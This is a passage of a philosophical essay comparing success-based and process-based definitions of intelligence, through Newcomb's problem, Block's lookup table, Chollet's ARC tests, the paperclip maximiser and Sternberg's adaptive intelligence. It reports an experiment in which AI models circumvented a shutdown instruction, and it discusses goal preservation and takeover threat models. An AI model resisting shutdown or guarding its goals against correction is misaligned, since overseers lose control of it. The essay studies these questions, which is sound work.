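Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks this reply misdescribes the game. The predictor pays people it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. If a demon instead killed everyone who used causal decision theory, that would prove nothing against the theory, just as poisoning everyone who took a flu drug wouldn't show that the drug was useless. Greene says two-boxers should accept that rational people end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. That position is consistent, but it means giving up the idea that rational choices lead to success on average.

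Greene traces the disagreement to what each side is testing. In a drug trial, researchers vary the drug and keep everything else the same. If we vary only the player's choice and keep the prediction the same, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. We could instead vary the method by which people make decisions, starting before the prediction. The predictor would then put the million in the box for most people whose method leads them to take only that box, and they would end up richer. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if it aims to do well in the second kind of test.

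He tests methods because he thinks it would be odd if rationality kept people from their goals, as bad luck, false beliefs and lack of ability can. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either answer, so players who follow it choose at random and win half the time. In practice a large majority say heads. If 80 per cent of people did so, two strangers would match 68 per cent of the time. Schelling concluded that whichever rule works best is rational, however people justify it.

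This does not mean copying whatever successful people do, because a method gets credit only for the success it causes. In another of Greene's cases, Susan would enjoy smoking. She believes that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a medical condition tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Non-smokers in this case get less cancer, but neither quitting nor adopting a theory on which she should quit would change whether Susan has the condition. Greene therefore concludes that she should smoke.

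Success-first theories give their strangest advice when both boxes are transparent. On these theories, a player who can see the million should still leave the $1,000. Greene reports that one philosopher called people who favour this choice "insane". She would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, and here evidential decision theorists agree with causal ones that she should. But the predictor will usually have foreseen that a player would take both and left the million out, so the people who tend to see the million are those whose method would have them leave the $1,000.

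Greene does not find any of the success-first theories he examines entirely satisfactory. Under one, people should make a resolution in advance and keep to it, which doesn't help a player who first hears of the predictor when she sees the boxes. If the predictor made its prediction before she was born, her method can't have caused it, and Greene says we would then be testing whatever produced her. *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes a family of theories that don't depend on when the prediction was made. Under these theories, the player should decide as though she were choosing the output of her decision procedure, which affects both her choice and the prediction.

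### How much success intelligence still needs

Newcomb's problem is a dispute about rational choice, and two very intelligent people can disagree about it. It matters to the definition of intelligence only if we suppose that more intelligent agents choose more rationally. In that case, a two-boxer has to accept that a more intelligent agent can do worse on average, even when its beliefs are accurate. Someone who accepts Greene's view can still connect intelligence with average success, but only through the agent's method rather than each choice.

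The ordinary version is one of the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula. Players who take one box have a 99 per cent chance of the million and those who take both have a 1 per cent chance, so one-boxers score higher. The score does not depend on when the money went into the box. The version with two transparent boxes does not fit the formula, because the player sees whether the money is there before she chooses, and its being there depends on what she would do next.

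A success definition therefore doesn't require success in any particular case. Someone might lose every game and still have chosen well each time, although after enough losses we would begin to suspect that she was missing clues. But the definition still requires a goal, and choices or methods that would serve it well on average if the world were as the evidence suggests. Someone who reasons very well and would still do badly under those conditions could be intelligent on a process definition, but not on a success definition.

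The same distinction applies to extinction. If an asteroid that nobody could have detected wiped out a species, the extinction would be no more evidence about its intelligence than the player's death in round 13 is about hers. If the species wiped itself out with weapons whose effects it understood, it would be more like a player who saw the gun and said yes anyway.

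## Block's lookup table and Chollet's ARC tests: success without intelligence

The player who says yes to the 13th banknote chooses intelligently but dies. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described the opposite case, a machine that always succeeds but, he argues, has no intelligence.

Block, a philosopher, was attacking a view inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considered a version of the view that didn't depend on a judge's opinion, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to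 anything anyone might say. He granted for the sake of argument that we could define "sensibly". By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than having more of it than somebody else.

Block then imagines a team of programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a remark, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with that remark, picks one at random and types its second line. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth line of one of them. Its replies are sensible for the whole hour, but it never works anything out, and Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

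Block argues that if intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, anything with that capacity is intelligent. But a lookup-table machine, he says, could have that capacity without being intelligent, so the capacity is not enough for intelligence. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

To show that the machine is not intelligent, Block compares it with Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and plays well against both. Jones is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. Once we know this, we no longer take his play as a sign of genius. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block adds that the machine would be just as stupid if its list had arisen by a cosmic accident, because it would still do very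 little with each remark it receives.

Block says only that an intelligent process needs more "richness" than searching a list. He thinks Martians could reason by methods very different from ours and still be intelligent. A process definition therefore need not favour human brains, though "richness" does badly on Carnap's test of exactness.

### Whether performance is all that matters

Legg and Hutter find Block's example "worrisome" and admit that it applies to their measure as much as to the Turing test. Two agents that behave the same way in every situation must get the same score, even if one reasons and the other searches a table. They reply that only performance matters.

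This is a good reply for someone who wants to build useful machines. It shows only that Legg and Hutter have no use for the distinction, not that Block's machine is intelligent. They are also measuring degrees of ability, while Block is asking whether the machine thinks at all.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* also considers the reply that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence. For example, the machine cannot discuss this morning's news. Block points out that a castaway who had heard no news for twenty-five years could still be perfectly intelligent. The machine also stops making sense when its hour is up. Block answers that people have limits too, since no human could keep up a conversation for five hundred years.

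### A table too large to exist

A text of 1,000 characters takes about a minute to read aloud. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are 50^1000 such texts, or about 10^1699. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Nearly all of the texts are gibberish, but if even one in 10^1000 made sense, there would still be about 10^699 sensible texts.

Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, based on a hundred sentences with 10^15 meaningful choices for each. The programmers could save space by storing one reply to each thing the other person might say, instead of every complete conversation, but they would still need to store about 10^750 replies.

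Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If somebody defines a parent as an adult who lives with a child, we can refute the definition by imagining a lodger in a family's home, without having to find a real one.

The answer works less well against someone who, like Carnap, treats a definition as a tool for a purpose. A definition that fails only for machines that cannot exist may still be a very good tool. Block considers this objection and replies that nobody had given the slightest reason to think the definition would be useful in science. Legg and Hutter do argue that theirs is useful, since it lets researchers compare very different machines on one scale.

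The definition could also require a machine to give sensible replies without a search that grows explosively as the conversation gets longer. Block replies that this concedes his point, since the new condition concerns how the machine produces its replies. The condition may also exclude humans, because our thinking may face the same explosive growth and only delay it long enough to get through a conversation.

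No lookup table could be large enough to sustain a long conversation on whatever subject comes up, so a real machine that does so must be using some other method. Its success is good evidence of a richer process. A high score on a hundred questions that the machine's builders have already seen is much weaker evidence, because a small table could hold all the answers.

### Chollet's measure of learning

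In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet worries about tables that programmers could actually build. He describes one that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. With unlimited training data, it could master any video game, because it would have stored something close to every situation it encountered.

Chollet thought the AI systems of the time worked in a similar way. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

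Builders can thus give a machine skill without intelligence, either by putting the answers in themselves or by training it on vast amounts of data. Chollet's measure charges for both. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far it had to go beyond that experience. This makes it a process definition that can, in principle, yield a number:

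I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω (omega) is the value placed on reaching it.
- C is a course of training that brings the system up to that level, and p(C) is the probability that its training goes that way. The sum Σ runs over all such courses, so a system that succeeds only sometimes loses marks.
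- P is prior knowledge, the fraction of the shortest solution to the task that the system already contains when training begins.
- E is experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training, as a fraction of the length of the same solution. Repeating a lesson adds to E only if the system failed to absorb it the first time.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the fraction of the solution that is still missing if we have the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

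Chollet measures these lengths by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do, so his measurements also depend on the choice of reference machine. But he gives simplicity a different role, because he gives credit for preparing for cases where the simplest account of the past is a poor guide to the future. In one of his examples, a learner sees that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 the label "true". The simplest rule, that positive numbers are true, fails on the next number, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that copied the label of the nearest known number would have got it right.

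Suppose two programs learn the same game, which has a value of 1 and whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Both start with 100 bits of the solution and always reach the required skill of 0.8, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. Program A needs 300 bits of experience. Program B needs 700 bits because it has to repeat the same lessons several times.

| | Skill reached | Prior knowledge (P) | Experience (E) | Intelligence |
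|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.0 |
| Program B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.5 |

The programs would score equally on a test of skill, but by Chollet's measure A is twice as intelligent. If A reached the required skill in only half of its training runs, its score would also fall to 0.5.

Block's machine scores about zero for conversation on Chollet's measure because it contains every answer at the start, so P is 1 and there is nothing left to generalise. A spider that spins a perfect web at the first attempt also gets about zero for web-spinning, however much food the web catches. Chollet treats inborn knowledge as something natural selection has put into the animal, much as programmers put answers into a machine. An animal can therefore owe its survival to inborn skills that add almost nothing to its intelligence.

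### Where success comes back

Chollet's formula still depends on success, because a system has to reach a level of skill before we can say how efficiently it got there. If the required level is 0.8, a program that learns very quickly but stops at 0.79 scores zero. Chollet also gives a version that uses the best level each system can reach instead of a fixed threshold. This version removes the drop to zero but still multiplies the result by skill.

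Somebody also has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet calls both the threshold and the value of a task subjective, and says that measuring intelligence in the absolute makes no sense. He relies partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Legg and Hutter escape the theorem by weighting problems unequally, while Chollet chooses the tasks that matter to humans.

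Chollet points out that humans are specialists too. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of going to the farthest remaining point each time.

A process definition can avoid this kind of success if it is based on the steps instead of the result. Terman's definition by abstract thinking and Wang's by adaptation do this, but they still need a standard. Someone who gets the logic wrong every time she tries to draw a conclusion is not good at abstract thinking, and a system that changes at random after each experience is not adapting to it. Such a definition requires the thinker to get something right, but this is a much weaker requirement than reaching a goal, and far weaker than surviving. We can check whether she got it right before we know how things turn out.

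We can seldom see each step a person or machine takes to reach an answer, so we usually test them and count the right answers.

### What the ARC puzzles measure

Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Chollet designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that limits prior knowledge and experience instead of measuring them. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then do the same to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or move a red shape until it touches a blue one. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and shapes, which Chollet thinks humans have from birth. The puzzles used for scoring are new to both the solver and its builders.

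The score is the fraction of puzzles solved, so it measures success, but under conditions meant to make success by lookup difficult. Chollet said that researchers should not use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Today's language models have learned from a large part of the internet before they attempt a puzzle. A high score shows that they can solve new puzzles, but not that they have learned as efficiently over their training as a person has over a lifetime.

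*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on these tests, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ by a factor of more than a thousand in efficiency, which it measures as performance relative to cost. Chollet's formula measures efficiency in terms of information instead, so it doesn't depend on the price of computing. He allows that the measure could also include computing, energy or the risk of learning. Risk matters to animals because the quickest way to learn something, such as whether a snake is poisonous, may also be the most dangerous.

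The best score on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the ARC competition's puzzles, was 24 per cent in 2025. A year later the winner scored 91.25 per cent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is closer to Chollet's definition because efficiency is part of the score. It puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions, so the player has to discover the aim as well as the rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the testers divide the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed, then square the result, capped at 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 0.01. The human used for comparison is the second best of ten first-time players. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower an AI's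 score.

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, people had solved all 135 of its environments, and every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human tested on 96 per cent of levels, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the tests. ARC Prize also observed that the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. A machine that only looked up moves would not need to work out the rules, so this is the kind of evidence Block asks for, which concerns how the model chooses its moves as well as how well it plays.

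### The model or the whole set-up

The ARC-AGI-3 results also depend heavily on the software around the model, called a harness. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. An alternative, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between steps and summarises long histories. OpenAI had used similar settings in July for its own test of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

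| Model, 2026 | Official or standard harness | With reasoning kept between steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

Neither column would give the intelligence of the model alone, on the view Barack and Jaegle (2022) defend in *Extended Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, such as its surroundings, tools and other people. They compare it to the disposition to light a bulb, which belongs to a battery, a wire and a socket together because all three are needed to light a bulb screwed into the socket. Likewise, each score in the table would belong to the model together with its harness, just as a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly.

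Barack and Jaegle's example of the bulb does not support their conclusion that we cannot compare the intelligence of different agents on a common scale. We can put two batteries into the same circuit one after the other and see which gives more light. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra with the same standard harness. The order might change with another harness, so we have to name the context, but we can still compare the agents. ARC Prize likewise reports the two harnesses separately because they "answer different evaluation questions".

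In a test with Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent in a familiar environment with a hand-written harness. It scored zero in an unfamiliar environment. Much of the first result probably came from the people who wrote the harness, as Jones's chess moves came from the grandmasters. The provider adapter is more like a notebook, since it keeps the model's own reasoning and supplies no strategy for the game. It seems fair to give the model most of the credit for what it does with the notebook, as we do with a student who works on paper.

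Even Block's machine can look intelligent if we include more of its context. Its programmers thought up all the replies, so they and the machine together are certainly intelligent. Chollet also considers the developers when he asks whether a task is new to them as well as to their system, but he does so to avoid crediting the system with their work. If intelligence belongs only to the whole, we cannot separate the machine's intelligence from its programmers'.

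### One ability or many

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra could learn new grid games as efficiently as a good human player. How much this shows about its intelligence depends on whether machines have a general ability that affects their performance on many tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach may measure a talent for one class of puzzle rather than a general ability.

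The same worry applies to human intelligence tests. Psychologists answer it by pointing out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They call the common factor g, and because of it a puzzle score is some evidence of a person's other abilities. Chollet compares this to physical fitness. Good runners tend to be good swimmers, so we can speak of general fitness, but even the fittest athlete would not survive on Venus. He thinks g is likewise general only across the tasks that humans do.

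We can't assume that abilities go together in the same way in a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI is likely to be "strange", with superhuman abilities, surprising gaps, and errors that few people would make. In their view, we can't infer broad ability from an excellent score on one kind of test, or a lack of it from a silly mistake. By this reasoning, the scores below 1 per cent in March were as poor a guide to the models' general intelligence as the perfect score in November.

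Oldenburg and colleagues describe the wider disagreement as one between realists and pluralists. Realists think there is a single capacity that different minds have to different degrees, so they would tend to read rising ARC scores as progress in that capacity. Pluralists would see a machine getting better at a certain kind of game. Oldenburg and colleagues put Chollet's test on the realist side because it combines many tasks into one score. The realist label describes the test better than it describes Chollet's own view, since he rejects a universal scale and claims only to compare systems over tasks that humans can do.

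Chilson and Schwitzgebel still define general intelligence as success, the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many environments. But they reject measuring it with a single number, because they think any set of weights will always have an alternative that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. This objection applies as much to the values in Chollet's formula as to Legg and Hutter's weights.

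But we don't always need weights to rank two systems. If one does at least as well as the other on every task we care about, and better on some, it ranks higher whatever the weights are. A newer model may well outrank an older one in this way. We can't rank humans and machines this way as long as each can do things the other can't, nor can we rank humans and bacteria.

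## The paperclip maximiser: intelligence in agents that do not aim to survive

A success definition allows an agent to have any goal, even one that most people would think ridiculous. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine far more intelligent than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. He argued that well-meaning programmers might build such a machine by mistake.

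The machine places no value on its own survival and keeps itself running only because it can't make paperclips when it is off. If it ran out of other material, it would have a reason to turn itself into the last few paperclips. By then it might have outlasted humanity by billions of years, so someone who judges intelligence by survival would have to rate it above us until it destroyed itself.

### Any level of intelligence with any goal

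Bostrom later named the idea behind the example the orthogonality thesis. He states in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph.

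The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) also separates a strong version of the thesis from a weak one. In the strong version, almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence whatever the environment, while in the weak version each combination only has to be possible in some environment. The weak version is enough for testing a definition, since a counterexample, like Block's lookup table, only has to be possible.

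Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". If the word means that, his orthogonality thesis is nearly true by definition, since we can't infer an agent's ends from its skill at finding the means to them. The thesis therefore can't persuade someone who thinks intelligence includes choosing sensible goals.

Bostrom treats having sensible goals as part of rationality rather than intelligence. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man might still be highly intelligent, because he could be excellent at getting what he wants.

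*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) denies that intelligence can be separated from values and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This explains well why animals care about food and danger, and Bostrom would expect the same of an alien that had evolved, but he is writing about machines, which need not have evolved. Even evolved creatures can come to want things that do nothing for their survival, as people do when they starve themselves for a political cause.

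### Whether an intelligent agent would question its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how people use the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI threatens humanity's existence. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second premise is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. This change of meaning makes the argument invalid.

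Müller and Cannon think the argument still fails if both premises use the instrumental meaning. A chess program can be superhuman at chess without having any information about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if somebody turns it off. People reason this way too. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could consider bribing or killing its opponent could not also consider that some things matter more than winning.

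If they are right, a success definition that takes goals as given leaves out part of intelligence, and the paperclip maximiser lacks that part.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could question its goal and then keep it. Suppose it wondered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would have to judge "better" by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would not switch.

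A paperclip maximiser might change its goal under a threat. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that offers to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser would accept for the sake of paperclips. Häggström can't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he sees no need for a second kind of intelligence.

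A commenter on *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, Cannon's forum post about the paper, made the related reply that under the orthogonality thesis, agents can consider moral claims but may not be moved by them. A machine might know that killing people is wrong, in the sense that it could pass any ethics exam, and not care.

Häggström admits that his reply could fail, because there might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and have to act on. He doubts this but does not rule it out. He also concedes that his reasoning is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal.

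In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the claim that a rational agent will protect its goal. They argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. On this view, the maximiser could lose interest in paperclips without being instrumentally irrational. But this gives it no particular reason to adopt ecosystems or survival as a goal instead.

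There is some evidence that intelligence and good values go together in people. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great 20th-century scientists supported the Nazis, although Werner Heisenberg may have been an exception. But scientists share human feelings and usually a human upbringing, so we can infer little from them about a mind that has neither.

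I think Häggström shows that a mind could examine its goal and reasonably keep it, which leaves open whether we should call such a mind fully intelligent. But siding with Müller and Cannon would not help the survival criterion. They think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them. An agent free to reconsider its goals could therefore decide against survival.

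### Why most agents try to survive

Müller and Cannon quote the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence. Some things, including survival, are useful for so many final goals that we can expect many intelligent agents to seek them, even if we know nothing about what those agents ultimately want.

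In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is not going to try to become one, because it would take too much time. Likewise, an agent that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to spend time strengthening its defences.

Gallow also tests the idea mathematically. He imagines an agent whose desires we pick at random, by giving each complete way the world could turn out a value independent of the others. He proves that this agent is as likely to prefer the first of any two options as the second. So if one option keeps the agent alive and the other kills it, there is an even chance that it prefers to live.

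The proof shows that intelligence alone does not favour survival. But random desires in Gallow's sense are very unlike the goals that people have or that a designer would choose. An agent with such desires might love a world with a million paperclips and hate an otherwise identical world with a million and one. A paperclip maximiser values every world by the same feature, its number of paperclips, and making more of almost anything is easier for an agent that still exists. Because goals of this sort are common, survival is often a useful means.

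*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the researchers told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to shut down. Thorstad does not find the original result surprising, since the models had been instructed to finish the problems. Their behaviour looks less like a wish to live than like that of Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which resists being switched off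 because it could not then complete its task.

The same reasoning can lead an agent to shut itself down. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that, under some fairly ordinary assumptions about its preferences, an agent will try to stop anyone pressing its off button if it expects to do better by staying on, and will press the button itself if it expects to do better by shutting down.

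Survival can be evidence of intelligence even if some agents have goals that require their own end. Suppose that 10 of every 100 agents have such goals, and survival helps the other 90 to reach theirs. Among the 90, good planners have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year and poor planners 30 per cent. Among the ten, good planners have a 10 per cent chance and poor planners 60 per cent, because poor planners often fail to bring about their own end. Overall, 82 per cent of good planners survive and 33 per cent of poor ones. Learning only that an agent survived therefore multiplies the odds that it is a good planner by about two and a half.

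If we then learn that this agent was one of the ten, its survival becomes evidence against its intelligence, and the odds that it is intelligent fall to a sixth of what they were at the start. This could not happen if intelligence meant survival. Similarly, a high temperature is often evidence of an infection, but a patient may also be hot from an hour in a sauna.

### Three agents with the same skill

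Suppose three robots in a flooding mine run the same planning program but have different goals. The first robot's goal is to keep running. The second's is to free twelve trapped miners, which requires it to hold a gate open until the water destroys the robot. The third's is to shut down permanently, but it must work out the code to a locked door to reach the switch. Each robot's plan has a 90 per cent chance of working, and the second and third robots survive if their plans fail.

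| Robot's goal | Chance of reaching it | Chance of surviving | Chance of surviving with a worse planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Free the miners | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Shut down | 90% | 10% | 50% |

A success definition ranks the three robots equally, which seems right, since they plan equally well. If we judge them by their own survival, the robot that wants to keep running ranks far above the other two. The last column shows the results with a planning program whose plans work only half the time. The rescue robot and the shutdown robot become five times as likely to survive, so by a survival criterion, planning badly would have made them more intelligent.

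Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems that, like the shutdown robot, have shutting down as their only final goal. In one version, the designers put the off button in a safe that opens only to someone who can crack its codes, and offer the AI access in return for useful work. If the AI learns to hack, it will open the safe and turn itself off instead of harming anyone. The end of its existence would then be evidence that it had gained a new skill.

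Some success definitions can also make an agent seem more intelligent just because its goal is easy. If the shutdown robot were standing next to an unlocked switch, it would reach its goal every time. It might then seem the most intelligent of the three under Sternberg's 2003 definition, skill in achieving whatever you want. To avoid this, we have to compare agents on the same goals. These robots share a planner, so if we swapped their goals, each would do as well as the robot it replaced. Legg and Hutter also compare agents on the same goals, by making the goals part of the environments.

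A defender of the survival criterion can reply that the group's survival counts, not the individual's. A honeybee that dies stinging a bear may save the hive, and the rescue robot is destroyed saving twelve lives. This reply is sensible, but the defender must also explain how a group's survival determines each member's score. If every member shares the group's score, the best and worst planners in the group are equally intelligent.

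If each member instead gets credit for what it contributes, the robot's score depends on how many other people are alive. If the miners are the last twelve people on Earth, its plan saves the human species, but the same plan makes almost no difference to the species if there are eight billion others. The shutdown robot gets no credit in either case, unless shutting down frees electricity that someone else needs.

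Bostrom suggests that continuity of goals might be a key part of survival for software agents. Because they can copy themselves and switch bodies, they may care less about a particular body than about whether agents with the same goal carry on. On this view, a paperclip maximiser that lost one of its factories could still count as surviving. But the rescue robot's goal does not need to carry on once the miners are out. If achieving the goal is enough to meet the survival criterion, that criterion has become a definition of intelligence by success.

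The defender might say instead that shutting down is a foolish goal. Sternberg, who counts wisdom as part of intelligence, could agree, and perhaps Müller and Cannon could too. But the rescue robot will not survive either, and few people would call its goal foolish. Anyone who thinks the shutdown robot's goal is foolish therefore needs a reason other than that the robot will be destroyed.

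## Sternberg's adaptive intelligence: survival of the species as the criterion

The rescue robot's destruction serves a purpose because it saves twelve miners, but a species that wipes itself out saves nobody. Sternberg argues that we should not call such a species intelligent, however well its members do on tests. He proposed his theory of adaptive intelligence in 2019 and developed it in an article and a book in 2021.

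### High scores on a damaged planet

Sternberg claims that psychologists almost always define intelligence as an ability to adapt to the environment. He includes definitions that mention learning or reasoning instead, because people learn and reason in order to adapt. He then takes the meaning of "adaptation" from biology, where a species becomes fitted to its environment as natural selection acts on inherited differences.

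Sternberg next looks at what clever people have done. They invented nuclear weapons, two of which killed about 200,000 people. They built industries that are changing the climate and polluting the air, and air pollution contributes to about 4.2 million deaths a year. They created antibiotics, which are now losing their effect because people overuse them. Meanwhile, average IQ scores rose by 30 points over the 20th century.

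If intelligence is adaptation, and people who score high on intelligence tests are making their planet less habitable, the tests must be measuring something else. Sternberg concludes that they measure general intelligence, or g, a set of mental abilities that matters in Western schools and offices but is at most vaguely connected with adaptation. Adaptive intelligence has to help a species, or at least a gene pool, survive and thrive.

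Sternberg's most vivid example is the original Superman story, in which the scientist Jor-El warns the people of Krypton that their planet is about to explode. They ignore him, and everyone dies except his son, the future Superman. Sternberg says the Kryptonians did the opposite of adapting when they let themselves die en masse, whatever they would have scored on an intelligence test. He thinks humans are now behaving in much the same way.

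The Kryptonians seem stupid because they ignored a warning, not because they died. Nor does survival show which of them were intelligent, since Jor-El dies despite understanding the danger, while his baby son, who understood nothing, lives. Sternberg says it makes no difference to his argument whether we count the survival of the species or of a person's own genes, but Jor-El fails by the first standard and succeeds by the second.

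The argument also depends on conflating different senses of "adapt". If the word means changing one's behaviour to suit one's surroundings, the engineers who build polluting factories may have adapted very well, and there is no paradox. If the word has its biological meaning, it is not true that almost all psychologists define intelligence as adaptation.

### Ways out of the paradox

Sternberg considers several ways to explain the damage without giving up the usual idea of intelligence. One is that general intelligence has nothing to do with biological adaptation, so a species can be intelligent enough to extinguish itself. He answers that eventually nobody would be left to decide whether this was right, and asks what intelligence is for if not adaptation. But a claim can be true even if nobody is left to check it, such as astronomers' prediction that the Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable.

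Sternberg objects to judging intelligence by how well individuals adapt, whatever happens to the species, because nobody has a clear definition of individual adaptation. Researchers check intelligence tests against school grades, job ratings and income, which matter more in some cultures than in others. In Alaska, he and his colleagues found Yup'ik children who could take a dog sled across many miles of frozen tundra without obvious landmarks, a trip that would have killed most of their teachers.

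This is a good objection to treating school grades as a universal standard, but it does not show that the survival of the species is a better one, because the Yup'ik children's skills also belong to individuals. Sternberg therefore adds that individual adaptation is "a biologically vacuous concept", because evolutionary biologists pay little attention to individuals. This is wrong, because natural selection works largely through differences between individuals in how well they survive and reproduce. A trait can spread because it helps its owners leave more offspring, even if it makes the species more likely to die out.

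In his book *Adaptive Intelligence*, Sternberg uses the tragedy of the commons to show how individual cleverness can ruin a group. Farmers share a pasture. One lets his cattle eat more than their share, the others copy him, and the grass runs out. Sternberg asks how intelligent the farmers really were.

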